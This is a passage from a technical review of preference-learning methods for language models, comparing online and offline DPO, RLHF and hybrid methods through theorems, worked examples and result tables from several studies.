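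The ranking of methods also reversed between small and large models in this study. SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference policy, went from worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion. But Li did not test any online methods above 1.5 billion parameters, so the reversal was shown only for SFT and offline preference methods.

### New responses and new labels

In the experiments by Lanchantin, by Li, and by Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, a program scored the new responses in maths and a fixed reward model scored them elsewhere, with no person judging them. A program that checks answers supplies a correct label for each new response, whereas a reward model can only extend what it learned from earlier comparisons. Swamy and colleagues make this limit precise with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that processing a set of comparisons cannot add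 information about people's preferences, and neither can sampling from the policy.

New responses can still help, because training may have made poor use of the existing comparisons. Suppose labellers in the running example compared only A and B, and DPO drifted to a policy that writes the wrong answer C 90% of the time, which the DPO loss permits. A reward model trained on the same comparisons might still score C below A and B, because C resembles losing answers to other prompts. Once the policy generates new responses, C will appear among them, and training against the reward model's scores will make C less likely without anyone having to judge it.

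If the reward model instead overrates C, as it did after one lucky win, generating new responses makes the problem worse, because the reward model scores C above A and B whenever C appears. New responses can correct a policy that has departed from its reward model, but new labels are needed to correct the reward model itself.

### Why one might expect no gap

It is not obvious why using an old reward model should help if it adds no information, and Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions it does not. Their main condition is that the policy and the reward model are equally expressive, meaning that every reward function the reward model can represent is the implicit reward of some policy the language model can represent, and vice versa. They also assume that training finds the exact optimum.

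The argument has three steps:

1. Fit the reward function r that best predicts the comparisons. The best policy for r under the KL penalty has an implicit reward equal to r, apart from a constant for each prompt.
2. The constant cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt are compared, so this policy predicts the comparisons exactly as well as r does.
3. No other policy can predict them better. If one did, its implicit reward would have fitted the comparisons better than r, which was already the best fit.

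The policy that RLHF reaches therefore also minimises DPO's loss. This result does not depend on how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the responses. With poor coverage there may be many optimal policies, but they are the same for both methods.

This condition is close to practice, where the policy and the reward model often start from the same network. Swamy and colleagues therefore designed an experiment to match the theorem as closely as they could. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, on the Reddit summarisation task. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same comparisons, and the reward model had one extra layer to produce its score. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model chose the best and worst. The loss and all settings were the same as for offline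 DPO.

Online DPO still won by 10 to 12 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap was about the same with smaller fractions of the training data. Both methods took the same number of steps from the SFT model, so extra training does not explain the gap. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. At least one of the theorem's conditions must fail in practice, and the explanations differ over which one.

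### Coverage and the reach of the penalty

Song and colleagues place the difference in how each method keeps the policy near the reference policy. Suppose the learned reward has an average squared error of ε on the reference policy's responses. They prove that, for both DPO and RLHF, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to

C × √ε,

where C is the largest value of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all responses and over a certain set of policies π. The sets are very different. For DPO it contains every possible policy, so the reference policy must give a reasonable probability to every response that any policy might write. For RLHF it contains only policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β, where R is the largest score, positive or negative, that the reward model can give.

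The two methods differ in whether the reward has a limit R. Developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores, so no response can gain an unlimited advantage. RLHF also measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses. DPO's implicit reward, β ln(π/π_ref), has no such limit and can become very large for a response that the reference policy rarely produces. Song and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives some response zero probability, a policy can satisfy DPO's loss almost perfectly and still have an infinite KL divergence.

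The running example shows how much a limit on the scores helps. Suppose labellers compared only A and B, β is 1, and the reward model's scores must lie between −1 and 1. A must score 1 above B to fit the comparisons, so the worst possible scores are 0 for A, −1 for B and 1 for C. The best policy for those scores writes C 30% of the time. That is a bad result, but DPO's loss allowed any share below 100%, such as 90%.

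Song and colleagues propose a hybrid method, HyPO, to repair DPO. Each training step computes the usual DPO loss on stored comparisons, then samples new responses from the current policy and uses them only to estimate KL(π ‖ π_ref). Training minimises the DPO loss plus λ times this divergence, where λ is a weight chosen by the developer. The new responses need no scores, so comparing HyPO with DPO can show what fresh text contributes through the KL penalty alone.

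| Reddit summaries | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL, DPO | KL, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-billion-parameter model | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8-billion-parameter model | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. On a second chat test, both methods improved the model, HyPO slightly more. PPO, which also uses scores for its new responses, still reached higher win rates than HyPO on the summaries. The missing penalty therefore seems to explain some of the gap between DPO and PPO, but not all.

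Swamy and colleagues raise further objections. Their online and offline runs used the same DPO loss with the same kind of regularisation, and the gap remained. SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference policy. Online methods have also outperformed offline ones on tasks where staying close to the reference policy helps little.

The requirement to cover every response also applies only in the worst case. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses described by two features, with values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The third response is the best but never appears in the data. Suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities and labellers prefer the second response to the first. DPO then shifts weight from the first feature to the second, so a step that lowers the first response's score by 0.5 leaves the second's unchanged and raises the third's by 0.5. The third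 response's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.51, while the other two become less likely. DPO finds the best response without any data on it because the change in weights that favours the second response over the first happens to favour the third even more.

### Rewards may be easier to learn than policies

Swamy and colleagues instead suggest that a policy can be harder to learn from limited data than a reward model, even if both can represent the same set of preferences. In many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a path reached the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every junction.

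DPO has to learn something harder than a reward model does, even though it trains on comparisons of complete responses. Its implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each term acts like a value Q(s, a), which depends on how well the response could still turn out after that token. An ordinary reward model gives the finished response a single score. If people's judgements follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons, since neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy under that rule. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies with too few comparisons to choose well.

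Several results fit this account. The ordinary reward model ranked held-out pairs of summaries more accurately than the same network did when its score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities. Adding the reference policy to the score, as DPO does, made the ranking even less accurate. The order of the three methods was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries is a simple task.

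Other experiments tested rival explanations. Nearly tripling the training data for online DPO with additional prompts barely improved the result. This counts against the idea that extra examples make the optimum easier to find even if they contain no new information, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku puzzle easier. A round of online DPO also improved the offline policy when every comparison came from the SFT model's own summaries, which counts against the idea that online training helps because reward models gain more than policies from varied data.

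The most informative tests are the two in which the gap between online and offline DPO closed. In the first, the model had to summarise each post in two words. Writing a good two-word summary takes almost no planning, so it should be about as easy as recognising one. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human-written summary. A perfect judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement here, although the policy still had room to improve, since another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

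Both results fit the explanation, but they do not rule out the others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so stored comparisons cover them much better, and Song and colleagues' account would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to improve the policy. The explanation also implies that the gap should disappear with enough comparisons, but it stayed constant across the dataset sizes tested. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

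### Giving the reward model's knowledge to an offline method

If the benefit comes from the reward model, an offline method should be able to use it without generating fresh responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human judge. This judge model labelled pairs from a public dialogue dataset and later scored the trained policies. They trained smaller Pythia models with DPO and iterative DPO, and fitted a separate reward model to the same labels for the iterative version.

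The separate reward model matched the true preference probabilities better than DPO's implicit reward did, and it was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new responses. A further test suggests this is because the implicit reward is flexible enough to fit noise. When the team flipped labels at random, the implicit reward could memorise them, but the separate reward model stayed at chance, even though both used the same underlying network. This supports Swamy and colleagues' view that the implicit reward is harder to learn from limited data.

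Their offline method, called DP3O, replaces each label with a mixture of the label and the reward model's prediction. The target probability that the recorded winner is better is

α + (1 − α) × p,

where p is the reward model's prediction and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO. Suppose A has beaten B once, and a reward model trained on many similar pairs predicts that A wins 73% of the time. With α = 0.5 the target is 0.865, which corresponds to an implicit reward gap of about 1.9. DPO would keep widening the gap without limit after a single win.

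The table gives results for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The win rate is the average of two comparisons, one against the starting model's responses and one against the preferred responses in the dataset. The second row shows the method of Fisch and colleagues, which trains the policy to directly match the differences in the reward model's scores between responses.

| Method | New responses | Win rate | Training time |
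|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 63.3% | 0.9 hours |
| Matching reward gaps | No | 64.6% | 1.5 hours |
| DP3O | No | 68.0% | 1.6 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | Yes | 72.7% | 2.7 hours |

DP3O scored 4.7 points higher than DPO and took 42% less time than iterative DPO, but iterative DPO scored another 4.7 points higher. Zhang, Zhou and Cai nonetheless describe DP3O and iterative DPO as comparable. Against the dataset's preferred responses alone, iterative DPO won 61% of the time and DP3O 53%. So an explicit reward model helps even on old responses, and something about the new ones helps further. The further gain may not come from their freshness, because iterative DPO trains on the best and worst of several responses, which may differ more clearly in quality than the stored pairs do.

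The team then added errors to the original labels by reversing 30% or 45% of the preferences. The average win rates in the table show how much iterative DPO depends on its reward model.

| Method | No added errors | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels reversed, they were barely better than random. Iterative DPO's win rate then fell with each round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%, as the policy learned more of the reward model's mistakes. In the running example, C's lucky win causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Offline methods were less affected because they could not generate new responses that exploited those mistakes.

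### When the labels are new as well

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study training in which each batch of new responses also gets new, correct labels. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of responses, a judge labels them according to people's true preferences, and DPO trains the policy on that batch. A better policy writes more responses like those of the best policy, so the next batch is more informative and improves the policy again.

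Let r be the distance between the current policy and the best one, measured in the model's parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kim and colleagues show that after a round with n comparisons the new distance satisfies

(new r)² ≈ C(r)/n,

where C(r) measures how poorly a policy at distance r may cover the best policy's responses. In the worst case they consider, C(r) is e²ʳ. Suppose training starts at r = 3, where C is about 403, and each round uses 1,000 comparisons. The first round brings r down to 0.63, where C is only 3.6. The second brings it to 0.06 and the third to 0.03. If all 3,000 comparisons came from the starting policy, C would stay at 403 and r would end at 0.37. Reaching 0.03 that way would take roughly 360,000 comparisons.

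Kim and colleagues prove the advantage for policies that adjust weights on fixed features, assuming people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The first batch must also be large enough to bring the policy closer to the target. The number of comparisons this takes is roughly proportional to the starting coverage coefficient, and generating new responses does not remove this requirement. In their experiments, on-policy DPO beat the offline version and improved steadily from round to round.

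The theorem holds only if the labels are correct, and a fixed reward model does not guarantee that. If it labels the new responses, the same process leads quickly to the policy that best fits the reward model's scores, whether or not people would agree with them. The maths runs of Lanchantin and colleagues come closer to the theorem's conditions, because a program could check each new answer. In their chat runs, and in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues and of Zhang, Zhou and Cai, an old reward model scored the new responses.

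The direct evidence discussed here for collecting new human labels is older and less certain. Ziegler and colleagues' summaries and Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents were both better when labelling continued during training. But the summarisation runs varied widely, and the Pong agents, unlike a pretrained language model, began with almost no skill.

Carefully chosen stored data can replace some of the rounds. Kim and colleagues analyse a hybrid method in which half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, designed before training so that the comparisons measure every feature well. With this method, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers good responses. The design requires known features and a separate calculation for each prompt, which would be difficult for a full-sized language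 model. Their analysis of the simpler method also suggests how to divide a limited number of labels among the rounds. Under a somewhat stronger assumption about coverage, the largest batches should come at the start, when the policy seldom produces good responses, and at the end, when the remaining differences are small and hard to measure.
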